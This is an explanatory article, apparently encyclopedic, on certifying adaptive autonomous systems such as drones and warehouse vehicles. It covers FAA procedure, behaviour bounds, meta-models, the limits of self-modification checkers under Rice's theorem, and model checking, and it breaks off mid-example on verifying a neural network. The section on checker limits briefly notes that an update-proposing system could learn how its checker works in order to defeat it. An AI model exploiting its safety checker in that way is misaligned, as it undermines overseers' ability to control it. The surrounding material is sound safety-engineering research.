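# Formal certification of autonomous adaptive systems

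## What a certificate says, and why adaptation undermines it

To certify a system, a body independent of its maker determines that the system complies with the rules that apply to it. Work on the formal certification of autonomous adaptive systems tries to extend this practice, using mathematically precise requirements and evidence, to machines that act without a person in control and keep changing their behaviour after approval. This is difficult because a certifier examines a system at one moment, but the certificate covers years of use, during which an adaptive system can start to behave in ways that nobody examined.

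### Regulations, standards and proof

In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues define regulations as the rules, policies and laws that an acknowledged authority sets to ensure safe design and operation. Standards are documents, usually written by expert panels, that give guidance on how to prove compliance. Verification means showing that a system meets its written requirements. Formal verification does this by mathematical proof or by checking the requirements against every possible execution of the system. Validation means showing that the requirements, and the system built to them, serve the system's real purpose where it will be used.

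A team can succeed at verification, by proving that the software meets its written requirements, and still fail at validation because the requirements are wrong. Suppose a team proves that a delivery drone's software obeys the requirement "never release the parcel while the camera detects a person below". The drone could still drop a parcel on a child hidden from the camera by a garden umbrella, without violating the requirement.

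Fisher and colleagues describe certification as a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. A certificate establishes that the law treats the system as "safe enough" and the risk of deploying it as acceptable. US aviation rules, as published in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), fit this description. Before certifying an aircraft design, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that it meets the applicable requirements, or that other factors make up for any it misses, and that nothing makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. The applicable requirements are normally those in force on the date of application, so the finding is relative to the aircraft's category and a particular version of the rules. An aircraft can therefore crash even though the finding was correct, or fly for decades without a certificate and hurt nobody.

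### From hazard list to frozen design

Civil aviation clearly illustrates the steps of an ordinary certification. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for large aeroplanes, engineers first list hazards as "failure conditions", each of which combines one or more failures or errors with the phase of flight and the circumstances in which they happen. They then rank each condition by its effect, from no effect on safety to catastrophic, which means multiple deaths. The rank sets how often the condition may occur. A major condition, which might injure passengers, may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in ten million hours for a hazardous condition, which might kill a few people, and about once in a billion for a catastrophic one, which must also never result from a single failure.

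These limits become requirements on the hardware and software, and the severity of the worst outcome also determines how rigorous the development must be. Exhaustive tests can show that simple equipment complies. For complex systems, the FAA concedes that exhaustive testing may be impossible because nobody can determine all the states the system might enter. It instead accepts "development assurance", which is planned work to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. Developers can do this work under a standard such as DO-178C, the main one for civil aviation software. Meeting the probability limits is also some evidence of compliance, but it may not be enough for the agency.

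The applicant then submits the design, test reports and calculations, and signs a statement of compliance. The FAA approves the "type design", which the eCFR defines as including the drawings and specifications that fix the product's configuration. Nobody may alter the aircraft or a part between the applicant's demonstration of compliance and the FAA's own test unless the FAA authorises it. The type design must also contain enough data to judge later products of the same type by comparison. One examination can therefore cover a thousand aircraft, because they all count as the same product for the purposes of the finding.

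Later changes go through review. The eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* classes a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Nearly everything else is major, and the applicant must show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules. If the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold, the change is automatically "significant", and the applicant must generally meet current rules where older ones might otherwise have sufficed. The rules therefore already treat a certificate as resting on assumptions. But the procedure starts when a person proposes a change, and nobody files an application when a flight controller retunes itself in flight.

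### Machines that adjust, decide and learn

Fisher and colleagues distinguish three kinds of system that people confuse in everyday speech. An automatic system carries out fixed, prescribed activities, perhaps with options its designers set in advance. An adaptive system changes its behaviour in response to feedback about itself or its surroundings. An autonomous system makes decisions and acts on them without direct human intervention, basing them on its current picture of the situation as well as the latest sensor reading.

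A delivery drone can be automatic, adaptive and autonomous at once. According to the FAA's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)*, the agency can certify some drones as a "special class" of aircraft because the standards for other categories do not suit them, and it bases approval partly on tests of durability and reliability. In an imagined drone of this sort, the parcel hatch opens in a set sequence, which is automatic. The flight controller adapts to the weight of the parcel. The planning software makes an autonomous decision to abandon a delivery because a crowd has gathered in the garden.

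The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI components, which finish training before use and then stay fixed, from "learning" ones, which keep changing in the operating environment. The maker of a learned component may collect data in flight and retrain it on the ground, but each new version goes through safety assurance before anyone installs it. A learning component has no finished version to examine, so the assurance has to cover the learning itself.

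### Four ways for a drone to change

The smallest change is a retuned parameter. The drone's flight controller multiplies each measured error by a number, called a gain, to decide how hard to correct. An adaptive controller adjusts the gain as a heavy parcel or a worn propeller alters the drone's response. In research for the FAA, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) found in *Verification of Adaptive Systems* that ordinary testing is inadequate even for this change. A gain is a real number, so the controller has infinitely many possible settings even inside a narrow permitted range. A tester also cannot easily say what output to expect, since it depends on a state that the controller reached through learning and that nobody can observe directly. Limiting the range helps, but a wrong value inside the limits can still make the controller less robust, and a sudden return to a default value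 can jolt the aircraft.

A switch between known configurations is much easier to certify. If a drone has six rotors and one fails, it might change to a five-rotor control scheme that engineers designed and tested on the ground. The list of schemes is short, and each can have its own evidence. Wilkinson and colleagues left controllers that pick their settings from a table out of their detailed analysis because standard methods can verify a few predetermined states. They do not count such a lookup as adaptation, because the controller never refines its settings based on results. A certifier still has to examine the switch, since a faulty trigger could select the five-rotor scheme while all six rotors are working.

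Retrained weights are harder to certify than adjusted gains. A neural network computes its output through layers of weighted sums, and training sets the weights. The network that picks out landing spots in the drone's camera image may have many thousands of weights, and no engineer can trace a single one back to a requirement, whereas a limit on a gain has a physical meaning that an engineer can analyse. The available evidence also tends to apply to only one set of weights. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a network for measuring aircraft fuel whose developers froze it after training and then proved that its output stayed bounded between the test points. If they had resumed training, they would have needed to repeat the proof. A network that trains in flight may also adapt to noise in the feedback or settle too slowly to keep the aircraft safe, and if it adds neurons as it trains, its calculations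 may take longer than the time available.

Finally, the drone might run newly generated code. For example, its planning software might write and run a routine for approaching a balcony, a kind of landing place its designers never provided for. This changes the program itself, and tests of the old program do not cover the new routine. Even if the routine is correct in isolation, it could cause harm by taking processor time from the flight controller and making it miss a deadline. Wilkinson and colleagues excluded self-modifying code from their worked example because it looked extremely difficult to model.

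### The assumptions that give way

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) sets out three assumptions about hazards that conventional certification often relies on: the set of hazards is finite, people can identify all of them beforehand, and the set stays the same for the life of the system. If these assumptions hold, the procedure makes sense, because a team that has dealt with every identified hazard has finished its work. Freezing the type design adds a fourth assumption, that the system in use is the one the certifier examined.

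Adaptation does not undermine all of these equally. Retuning a gain may not change the hazard list, which included "loss of control" from the start, but it does mean that the drone in the air no longer matches the one examined. If two identical drones leave the factory and one works on a windy coast while the other works in a sheltered valley, their controllers will hold different gains after a month. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that one can predict an adaptive system's performance only by knowing its learning history, which differs between these two drones. An inspector can therefore no longer predict what either will do by comparing it with the approved type.

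New behaviour can make the hazard list incomplete. Engineers who wrote the list for a drone that lands on lawns had no reason to include the hazards of landing on a balcony. Fisher and colleagues point out that designers are already unsure what a complex environment will contain, and that online learning also makes them unsure what their own system will do there. Engineers can extract a model of the system's behaviour from logs and check it against the requirements, but the result covers only the logged executions, and others remain possible.

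A reasonable reply to the complaint about identity is that if the approved design includes the adaptation mechanism and its limits, a drone that retunes within those limits is still the approved drone, much as an aircraft remains the same type when its flaps move. This reply works to the extent that someone can state the limits and prove something about everything within them. That is plausible for one gain with a permitted range, but so far it mostly hasn't been shown for a planner that writes its own code.

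### When the surroundings change

The evidence behind a certificate can also become outdated when the system itself stays fixed. Suppose the drone's camera network never changes after approval, but many buildings with mirrored glass go up in the town it serves, and the network begins to mistake reflections of the sky for open space. The evidence still describes the network accurately, but no longer covers the conditions in which it works. The FAA roadmap treats this as a matter for in-service monitoring, as with any conventional aircraft whose environment no longer matches what its designers considered.

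A system's operating domain is the set of conditions in which it is approved to work, such as weather, speed, height, terrain or, for a medical device, the group of patients. FAA guidance for large aeroplanes gives the basic rule that equipment should be used in conditions no more severe than those for which it qualified. For example, Amazon did not request certification for its MK27-2 delivery drone to fly into known icing, according to the Federal Register (2022), which published the drone's airworthiness criteria. Known icing is therefore outside the drone's domain, although no one has determined whether the drone could handle it.

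In an adaptive system, changes in the environment and changes in the software interact. If a drone's controller retunes itself for gusty weather, the drone may then fly into calm air with gains still set for gusts. An investigator who checks only whether the weather stayed within limits, or only whether the software was the approved version, could miss the cause of a failure.

### Bounds on behaviour

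If a system's configuration can change, its certificate has to rest on something fixed. A behaviour bound can serve this purpose by stating precisely what the system must never do, or must always do within a stated time. The certifiable claim is then that behaviour stays within the bound, whatever the current settings, as long as conditions stay within the operating domain. Fisher and colleagues propose that the machine carry a self-model (a description of itself) and a safety model (a record of its certified limits) so that it can check the claim as it runs.

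Computer scientists divide statements about behaviour over time into safety properties and liveness properties, a distinction Leslie Lamport introduced in 1977. "Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that a drone never flies above 120 metres. If a run violates the property, it does so at a specific moment, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that a drone eventually comes down after losing its radio link. Any finite run can be continued in a way that satisfies this property, so no finite recording can prove a violation. The property also doesn't require a safe landing, so a drone that hovers until its battery dies and then falls onto a roof satisfies it.

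Adding a deadline and a place turns the requirement into a safety property. If the drone must be on the ground at a clear landing spot within 90 seconds of losing the link, then the clock must never reach 90 seconds with the drone anywhere else, so a breach happens at a definite moment. One test run can show that the drone violates the requirement, and an onboard monitor can detect a failure when it occurs, provided that the clock keeps running. However, somebody must choose the deadline, and whether it is the right one is a question for validation. A proof that the drone always lands within 90 seconds is no help if the battery lasts for only 60.

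The flight controller that Wilkinson and colleagues used as their example needed both kinds of property. The safety property was that its parameters stay within predetermined ranges that guarantee stability and controllability. The liveness property was that the control error, the gap between the commanded and the actual response, eventually converge to approximately zero. A controller that took ten minutes to settle after wing damage would satisfy this liveness property, even though the aircraft might not stay in the air that long. Their list of constraints for developers therefore includes a maximum convergence time.

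## Specifying what a system may change into

A behaviour bound specifies what must remain true of a system, but a proof must also cover a definite set of cases. For a system that changes itself, those cases are everything it may change into, and someone has to describe that set before a certifier can reason about it.

### States, configurations and the meta-model

One example is a small warehouse vehicle that must never drive into a stationary obstacle. Its running state is whatever varies from moment to moment, such as its position and speed. Its configuration stays the same between adaptations and consists of a speed cap v of 1, 2 or 3 metres per second and a choice between two sensors, one with a range s of 6 metres and one that uses less power but has a range of only 2 metres. The meta-model defines which configurations are legal and which moves between them the software may make.

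An obstacle may first come into view at the very edge of the sensor's range. The vehicle then rolls on at full speed for a reaction time t and brakes at a rate a, so it stops in time if

v²/(2a) + vt ≤ s.

With a = 1 m/s² and t = 0.5 s, the six configurations come out like this:

| Speed cap | Distance needed to stop | 6 m sensor | 2 m sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 m | legal | legal |
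| 2 m/s | 2 + 1 = 3 m | legal | illegal |
| 3 m/s | 4.5 + 1.5 = 6 m | legal | illegal |

Four of the six configurations are legal, and the meta-model must also restrict the moves between them. The software must not switch straight to the short-range sensor from a cap of 3 m/s, because the vehicle would need 6 metres to stop and the sensor would cover only 2. The vehicle has to slow down first. The software can lower the cap instantly, but the vehicle takes two seconds and 4 metres to brake from 3 m/s to 1 m/s. If the software switched sensors as soon as it lowered the cap to 1 m/s, the configuration would be legal but the vehicle would still be moving too fast for it. The condition for switching must therefore depend on the running state and require a measured speed of at most 1 m/s.

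### What a certifier has to establish

Let c₀ be the initial configuration, let c → c′ mean that the meta-model permits a change from c to c′, and let φ be the behaviour bound. As long as conditions stay within the operating domain, two things must hold:

1. In every configuration reachable from c₀ by a finite sequence of permitted changes, every run of the system satisfies φ.
2. During every permitted change c → c′ from a reachable configuration, φ holds at each moment until c′ is fully in effect.

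The hasty sensor switch shows why a certifier needs the second condition. Both configurations are safe once the vehicle is within its cap, and the only danger is in the two seconds before that. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2014) sets the same condition for adaptive software in general, requiring that its properties hold before, during and after adaptation.

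If c₀ satisfies the bound and every permitted change preserves it, then by induction the bound holds after any finite sequence of permitted changes, so nobody has to check each sequence separately. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) contains a proof of this form for AI agents that may create subagents or swap models and tools while they work. The paper presents the result as a schema of assumptions rather than a standalone guarantee, because someone must still show that each actual rule for changing the system preserves safety.

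*On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata* (2025) gives a similar theorem for hybrid automata, which are models that combine continuous motion with sudden switches. Under this theorem, a safety property holds in every run of a family of such systems if and only if every kind of step preserves it, whether continuous motion, a jump between modes or an update to the connections between systems. The "only if" depends on treating every admissible state as a possible starting point. Otherwise, a check might fail at a state that the system never reaches.

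A table can list a meta-model's configurations when there are six of them, but not when the number of components varies. *Verification of Configurable SRA Systems* (2026) describes the whole space of configurations with logical formulas and reduces the proof to a local contract for each type of process, which the verification tool Dafny can check. This proves that a safety property holds at the end of every scheduling cycle. The paper leaves properties that span several cycles to future work, so the method cannot yet prove a bound on how a slow change proceeds.

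### Behaviour below, structure above

In *Adaptability Checking in Multi-Level Complex Systems* (2014), Merelli, Paoletti and Tesei put a meta-model into a form that a computer can check. The lower level of their model, B, is a finite state machine that describes the system's behaviour. The upper level, S, is a second state machine that regulates B. Each state of S has a constraint on quantities observable in B and represents the set of B states that satisfy it. Each transition of S has an invariant, a condition that must hold while the system moves from one such set to another.

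The system obeys its current constraint for as long as it can. Adaptation begins only when every available next step would break the constraint. B may then follow any path that respects the invariant, and adaptation ends as soon as a step lands in the target region. A system is weakly adaptable if it has at least one way to keep going in which its adaptations can succeed, and strongly adaptable if every adaptation succeeds whichever path it takes. In computation tree logic, a notation for statements about a system's possible futures, strong adaptability reads

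AG((adapting ⇒ AF steady) ∧ progress).

In words, at every point on every path (AG), the system can take another step and, if it is adapting, will eventually reach a steady state on every path from there (AF). For weak adaptability, "some path" replaces "every path" in both places. Both machines are finite, so a model checker, which explores every reachable state, can decide whether either property holds in time proportional to the number of states and transitions.

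Merelly and colleagues try this on an airport vehicle that drives on a main road until congestion forces it onto a secondary one. Their first structural level has a normal mode and a fallback mode, in which the vehicle uses the secondary road and avoids top speed. With this level, the system is strongly adaptable. The second structural level has only the normal mode, so a vehicle that leaves the main road counts as "adapting" until it returns. The system is then only weakly adaptable, because the vehicle can return but can also stay on the secondary road forever. The vehicle's physical behaviour is the same in both cases.

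Weak adaptability is not enough for certification, because traffic decides which path the vehicle takes. Strong adaptability is closer to what certification needs. It guarantees that changes finish, but during a change B may do anything the invariant allows, and an invariant can be as loose as "true". If the designers choose every constraint and every invariant so that each implies φ, then φ holds throughout, and strong adaptability also guarantees that no change gets stuck halfway. However, the formula cannot express time limits, so a requirement that a change finish within two seconds needs a model that includes time.

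### The loop that makes the changes

A meta-model defines what the software may do, but the system also needs a mechanism for choosing among the permitted actions. Many designs use a loop that Kephart and Chess proposed at IBM in 2003. A monitor collects data about the system and its surroundings, an analyser determines whether the system needs to change, a planner chooses actions, and an executor carries them out. All four share a store of knowledge. In the warehouse vehicle, the monitor might register a low battery. The analyser would then determine that the vehicle should save power, and the planner would produce the sequence "lower the cap, wait for 1 m/s, switch sensors".

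Cheng and colleagues replace the store of knowledge with models that the system keeps up to date as it runs, and they add a check to each stage. One check compares the plan with the requirements before execution, and another confirms afterwards that the system is still in a safe state. The models are causally connected to the system, so a change in the system can update the model, or a change in the model can make the system adapt. Analysis is also easier at run time because quantities that were unknown at design time now have values. For a vehicle capped at 1 m/s, for example, the analysis need only cover the moves available from that state. But such a local check can miss a dead end several changes away, which an exhaustive search at design time would find.

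Researchers have formalised the loop in several ways. AMOEBA, a method that Cheng and colleagues describe, checks what the program does between changes separately from the changes themselves, using a temporal logic with an operator for adaptation. In PobSAM, which Merelli and colleagues discuss, managers switch to a new configuration only once the system has reached a safe state, which is what the warehouse vehicle needs. Such work was rare for a long time. *A Survey of Formal Methods in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Iftikhar and colleagues, 2012) found only 75 relevant studies in the main journals and conferences from 2000 to 2011, few of which used model checking or theorem proving.

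Keeping the adaptation rules in one place also prevents mistakes. *Adaptivity Engineering* (Luckey, 2013) describes a crisis management system for police and fire services that pauses when communication fails and resumes when it returns. If designers scatter the pausing rules through the ordinary program and leave some incomplete, the system may keep pausing and resuming for different reasons and become unstable. Luckey therefore developed a separate language for adaptation rules, with model checking to test them. A more recent example is SUAVE, a pipeline-inspection system for underwater vehicles. It reconfigures itself using a meta-model of the vehicle's skills, according to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026).

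### A self-model and a safety model

Fisher and colleagues propose two runtime models of this kind, a self-model and a safety model. The self-model describes each component and how it should behave, and the system updates this model as parts wear or fail. The safety model holds the assumptions, expectations and mitigations from the original safety case in a form the software can query. A system that detects that it has left its certified bounds, or is close to leaving them, can act to keep the problem from getting worse, but it cannot recertify itself.

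In one of their examples, the self-model includes a sensor's expected rate of 20 updates a second. If the rate drops to 10, the software can conclude that the sensor has malfunctioned, and it might notify the operator, change the mission or rely on other sensors. It also needs the safety model to determine how much the fault matters. Suppose the warehouse vehicle's half-second reaction time, t, includes a wait of up to 0.05 seconds for the next reading. At half the update rate, the wait grows to 0.1 seconds and t to 0.55 seconds. Stopping from 3 m/s then takes 6.15 metres, just over the sensor's range, while the other three legal configurations still satisfy the inequality. The vehicle can therefore lower its speed cap to 2 m/s and keep working.

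A sensor that reports at the right rate but sends wrong data is harder to catch. Fisher and colleagues suggest that the self-model also describe the form of data to expect. For example, as the warehouse vehicle approaches a wall, the measured distance should shrink by the distance the wheels roll. Checking this would expose a sensor that reads every distance 10 per cent too long, but not one that adds a metre to every reading.

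The quality of the self-model matters as much as the monitoring. In another example from Fisher and colleagues, an unmanned aircraft must send its flight status to the user at least once a second. Its self-model defines the antenna as working if and only if the aircraft can both send and receive. After damage, a monitor infers from "the antenna is not working" that the aircraft cannot send, and raises the alarm. But the aircraft may have lost only the ability to receive, a case they also describe, in which it still meets the requirement. A self-model that listed sending and receiving separately would have avoided the false alarm. Fisher and colleagues expect engineers to write the first monitors by hand, because extracting them automatically from long, informal safety documents would be extremely complex.

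### Why no algorithm can certify every self-modification

All of this confines the system to changes that somebody has described. Letting the system rewrite itself freely, with a certification program examining each new version, would be more flexible, but no such program can be fully general. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether it has a given behavioral property. His theorem covers every property that concerns what a program does, rather than how its text looks, and that some programs have and others lack.

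A program's behaviour can depend on a question that no algorithm can answer. If a checker could always tell whether a drone program will ever fly the drone above 120 metres, it could also tell whether any given computation finishes. For any computation, we can write a drone program that runs it on the ground and then climbs to 130 metres, so the drone breaks the limit exactly when the computation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell whether every computation finishes, so no such checker can exist.

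Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a variant that needs only a few lines of code. The program tests the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, still open in November 2026, is true. He also proves that, for rules of the form "never do this", running a program will eventually expose any violation, but no procedure can confirm every safe program without also confirming some unsafe ones.

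Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply the same reasoning to updates. They consider an automatic gate that must always reach a decision and accept exactly the updates that improve the system. They construct an update that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate approves it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. Adding randomness to the gate does not help. The theorems do not cover gates that consult a human, but they give no reason to think a human would do better on such cases.

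### What the theorem leaves possible

Rice's theorem shows that no single algorithm can decide a nontrivial property of behavior for every program. It does not rule out proofs about particular programs, including ones that modify themselves. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system will stay safe under unrestricted self-modification, and concludes that verifiable lasting safety and unrestricted self-modification exclude each other. That conclusion is right as a statement about a universal test. But if a drone may rewrite its whole route planner but cannot change the circuit that limits its altitude, an engineer can prove the altitude bound without examining the planner.

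A checker can also accept only the updates it can prove safe and refuse the rest, so that it never approves an unsafe one. Hard cases may also be uncommon. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstruction comes from programs built to defeat the checker rather than from typical ones. This result is less reassuring if the system proposing the updates can learn how its checker works.

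Every real computer has finite memory, so a checker could in principle examine all its states. But a machine with m bits of memory has 2^m states, which is already more than 10³⁰ for 100 bits, and Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is never wrong must sometimes take on the order of 2^m steps. The practical solution is to restrict the changes a system may make. The warehouse vehicle's meta-model requires six inequalities and a condition on each move, and no theorem of computability rules out checking these.

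### What restriction costs

Restricting what a system may change into rules out good changes along with bad ones. Designers of programming languages have long accepted this tradeoff. As *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) explains, type systems limit how programmers may structure a program so that a compiler can guarantee certain properties before the program runs.

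Solving the inequality for v shows that the warehouse vehicle can safely travel at up to about 1.56 m/s with the 2-metre sensor. The meta-model allows only whole-number speeds, so the vehicle is limited to 1 m/s, more than a third below the safe maximum. Replacing the three caps with the inequality itself would recover the lost speed. The meta-model would then contain infinitely many configurations, but the proof would still be a line of algebra.

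When programs are unrestricted, no refinement of a rulebook makes it cover every compliant program. Pérez-Acle shows that any sound rulebook of n bits omits some compliant program of about n bits, so lengthening the rulebook only moves the gap to longer programs. Moser and colleagues similarly show that gates requiring a proof with each update never accept a bad update but exclude infinitely many good ones.

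Limiting how long the gate tests each update makes the decision computable, but the guarantee then covers only what happens within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates, each of which makes the system solve one task faster but stop solving another that it used to solve slowly. With six tasks, three accepted updates raise the number solved within the limit from zero to three, while the number solved at all falls from six to three. None of the updates is designed to deceive the gate. The loss occurs because the gate compares each version with the last on a partial measure, whereas the certification goal requires every change to preserve the same fixed bound.

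Farrell and colleagues warn that badly chosen constraints can produce a system that is safe only because it has lost any meaningful autonomy. Merelli and colleagues accept a milder limit on autonomy by modelling only "closed" adaptation, in which the set of adaptive actions is fixed and the system cannot add new ones while running.

### Changes that nobody foresaw

One objection to a meta-model is that it contains only what its designers thought of. Fisher and colleagues repeat a warning from aerospace engineering that safety analysis is likely to fail completely if people use a system in ways its designer did not anticipate.

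When the system itself chooses a change, the software can refuse whatever the meta-model does not permit, so an omission from the meta-model reduces performance rather than safety. Designers can also write the meta-model as a constraint instead of a list, so that it covers configurations they did not anticipate. If the warehouse later buys a sensor with a 4-metre range, the inequality already gives a safe speed for it of about 2.37 m/s.

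A system cannot refuse changes that its environment imposes. Dust might cut the long-range sensor's reach to 2 metres while the vehicle is travelling at 3 m/s, which puts the vehicle in an illegal configuration. Designers can model such events as transitions made by the environment. Fisher and colleagues suggest building an environment model in which any subsystem may fail at any time, and using a model checker to explore what follows. For the vehicle, the analysis would show that the last clear reading covered 6 metres and that the vehicle needs exactly 6 metres to stop. Braking at once is therefore safe, but leaves no margin.

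The objection is strongest for quantities that the model omits. On a wet floor the vehicle might brake at only 0.5 m/s², and stopping from 3 m/s would take 10.5 metres. If the designers treated the deceleration a as a constant, the meta-model still has the same four legal configurations, and checking it will not reveal the error. The vehicle could monitor this assumption of the safety case by comparing its actual braking with the predicted figure, but only if somebody thought to have it measure braking.

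The remaining option is to keep the system in places where surprises are rare, for instance by approving the vehicle only for dry indoor floors. Farrell and colleagues regard such limits as deliberate and often appropriate engineering choices, and they find the clearest successes of autonomy in closed factories and warehouses. One of their case studies is a maintenance robot for solar farms, which works inside a fence. A household robot, however, has to work around children and pets, and Farrell and colleagues still count modelling such open surroundings among the main obstacles to verifying autonomous systems.

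## Proving decision software and neural networks before deployment

A meta-model defines which configurations a certifier must consider, but each one still needs a proof that its behaviour stays within the bound. A line of algebra was enough for the warehouse vehicle's speed caps. Decision software and neural networks have far too many cases for that, so engineers use programs to search through them.

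### Model checking

A model checker takes a finite model of the system, made up of states and the steps between them, and a property written in temporal logic. It explores every state the model can reach, then either proves that the property holds or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps from the start to a violation.

Suppose two warehouse vehicles share an aisle that is too narrow for both. Each vehicle is away from the aisle (A), committed to entering it (C) or inside it (I), so the pair has 3 × 3 = 9 states. Both start away, and one vehicle moves at a time. A vehicle may commit if the other is not inside. Once committed, it enters, and later it leaves. The property is

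G ¬(I₁ ∧ I₂),

which means that at every moment (G), it is not the case that both vehicles are inside.

The checker starts from AA, adds every state one step away, then every state one step from those, and continues until it finds nothing new. With this software it reaches a collision:

AA → CA → CC → IC → II.

The second vehicle committed after the first had committed but before the first had entered. Both obeyed the rule, and a test drive would expose the fault only if the timing happened to be right. The engineer can fix the rule by letting a vehicle commit only when the other is away. The search then reaches only five states (AA, CA, IA, AC and AI), so the vehicles never collide in any run of the model, however long.

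The repaired software still fails a liveness property. If the engineer asks whether the second vehicle eventually enters the aisle, the checker returns the loop AA → CA → IA → AA, which the first vehicle can repeat forever.

Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) stress in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that such guarantees apply to the model, not the actual system. The model here treats checking the aisle and committing to it as a single step. If real vehicles exchange delayed radio messages, both can check before either commits, and the collision is possible again. The property can also be inadequate. Fisher and colleagues point out that an air traffic control system could keep the airspace free of conflicts by grounding every aircraft, so its specification must also include how much traffic it has to handle.

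### Too many states

Every additional vehicle multiplies the number of states by three, so ten vehicles have 59,049 combinations and twenty have about 3.5 billion. This growth is known as state explosion, and it also affects decision software. According to Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, a simple driving planner might need fewer than five states, but handling the awkward cases can take at least three interacting state machines with more than 20 states each. That makes over 9,000 combinations, which is too many for a person to check but easy for a model checker. A few dozen more variables can make the search too large for a computer as well.

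Abstraction reduces the number of states by merging those whose differences don't matter to the property being proved. If software records a vehicle's speed in centimetres per second, a range of 0 to 3 m/s gives 301 values. The rule for switching to the short-range sensor depends only on whether the speed exceeds 1 m/s, so two values are enough. The smaller model must allow everything the original could do. A proof that nothing bad happens then carries over to the original, but a counterexample may not, because the smaller model also allows impossible behaviour, such as dropping from 3 m/s to 1 m/s in an instant. The engineer has to check whether the real system can produce the counterexample and, if it can't, add detail to the model.

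Assume-guarantee reasoning checks components separately instead of building the combined model. If component M₁ satisfies a guarantee G whenever its surroundings satisfy an assumption A, and M₂ satisfies A in any surroundings, then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy G. For example, a braking controller might always stop within 6 metres if no requested speed exceeds 3 m/s, and the planner might never request more. If each has 1,000 states, the checker examines about 2,000 states instead of as many as a million. When two components rely on each other, the argument could become circular, so engineers prove that each component's guarantee holds at the next step if the other's has held so far.

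This method suits adaptive systems because engineers can change the planner without invalidating the proof about the brakes, as long as every version keeps the same guarantee. It fails when engineers leave an assumption unstated. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a driverless car whose steering controller limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed, to protect the steering system. When the planner requested a sharp turn at low speed, the car could not follow the path and headed towards a concrete barrier. The safety system braked, which tightened the steering limit further, and the car could end up stopping and starting in the middle of an intersection. Each component worked as intended, but the steering controller relied on an unstated assumption about how sharply the planner's paths could bend. The cause was a poor choice of parameters for those paths.

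### Three layers of decisions

No single method suits a whole autonomous system. In their 2020 framework, Fisher and colleagues divide such a system into three layers and consider five ways of checking them. Only two, model checking and theorem proving, can cover every case. In theorem proving, a person constructs a proof that a computer checks. The other three are static analysis, which scans code for common faults without running it; runtime verification, which monitors the current run; and testing.

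| Layer | What it does | In aviation | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Responds quickly to feedback | Autopilot | Theorem proving, model checking of simplified or continuous models, runtime verification, testing |
| Rules | Follows explicit rules in normal situations | Rules of the air | All five |
| Principles | Decides what to do when the rules don't settle the matter | Airmanship | Model checking, with a few proposals for theorem proving and runtime verification |

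Ordinary traffic can require the third layer. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give the example of a car badly parked beside a double white line in Singapore. One official handbook suggests leaving a metre when passing a parked vehicle, and another prohibits crossing the line. Unless the lane is wide enough, a driverless car cannot pass without breaking one of these rules. Checking its manoeuvres against both cannot resolve the conflict, so someone has to decide which rule matters more and write that priority down.

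Fisher and colleagues suggest basing the properties to verify on what a human must demonstrate to get a licence for the same job. Pilots have to know the rules of the air, for example, and researchers have formally verified the decision-making program of an unmanned aircraft against some of these rules. Human examinations leave out abilities that examiners take for granted, such as noticing that a wing has come off, and designers have to provide for these explicitly.

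### Why explicit decisions are easier to check

The verified aircraft program was a rational agent, meaning software that chooses actions using explicitly stored beliefs, goals and intentions. A "belief" is a variable, such as one recording that the garden is occupied, so a property can refer to it: "the drone abandons a delivery only if it believes that the garden is occupied or the battery is low". The checker can therefore examine why the software acts as well as what it does. Fisher and colleagues illustrate the difference with a speeding car. An outside observer cannot tell whether the car has the wrong speed limit stored or has calculated that speeding is the only way to avoid a crash.

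Model checkers can also work directly on the agent's program code. This removes any doubt about whether a separate model matches the program, but the search is slower. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a similar use of model checking on Care-O-bot, a domestic robot whose movements, speech and lights follow high-level rules. It also describes verification support for new behaviours that users create.

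A learned controller has no such variables, only weights, so a property can constrain its inputs and outputs but not its reasons for acting. Learning can handle tasks too large for hand-written rules, so many systems combine an explicit agent with learned perception. A proof about the agent then shows only that it acts properly given its beliefs, which may be false, as with the child hidden by the garden umbrella.

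### A network small enough to check by hand

To verify a neural network N, an engineer specifies a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The claim is that N(x) lies in Y for every x in X. The verifier searches for an input in X whose output lies outside Y, and the claim holds if none exists.

Suppose a tiny network helps the drone return to the centre of a landing pad. The input x is the drone's sideways offset, between −1 and 1 metre, and the output y is the speed of the correction in metres per second. The network has two neurons:

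h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂.

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

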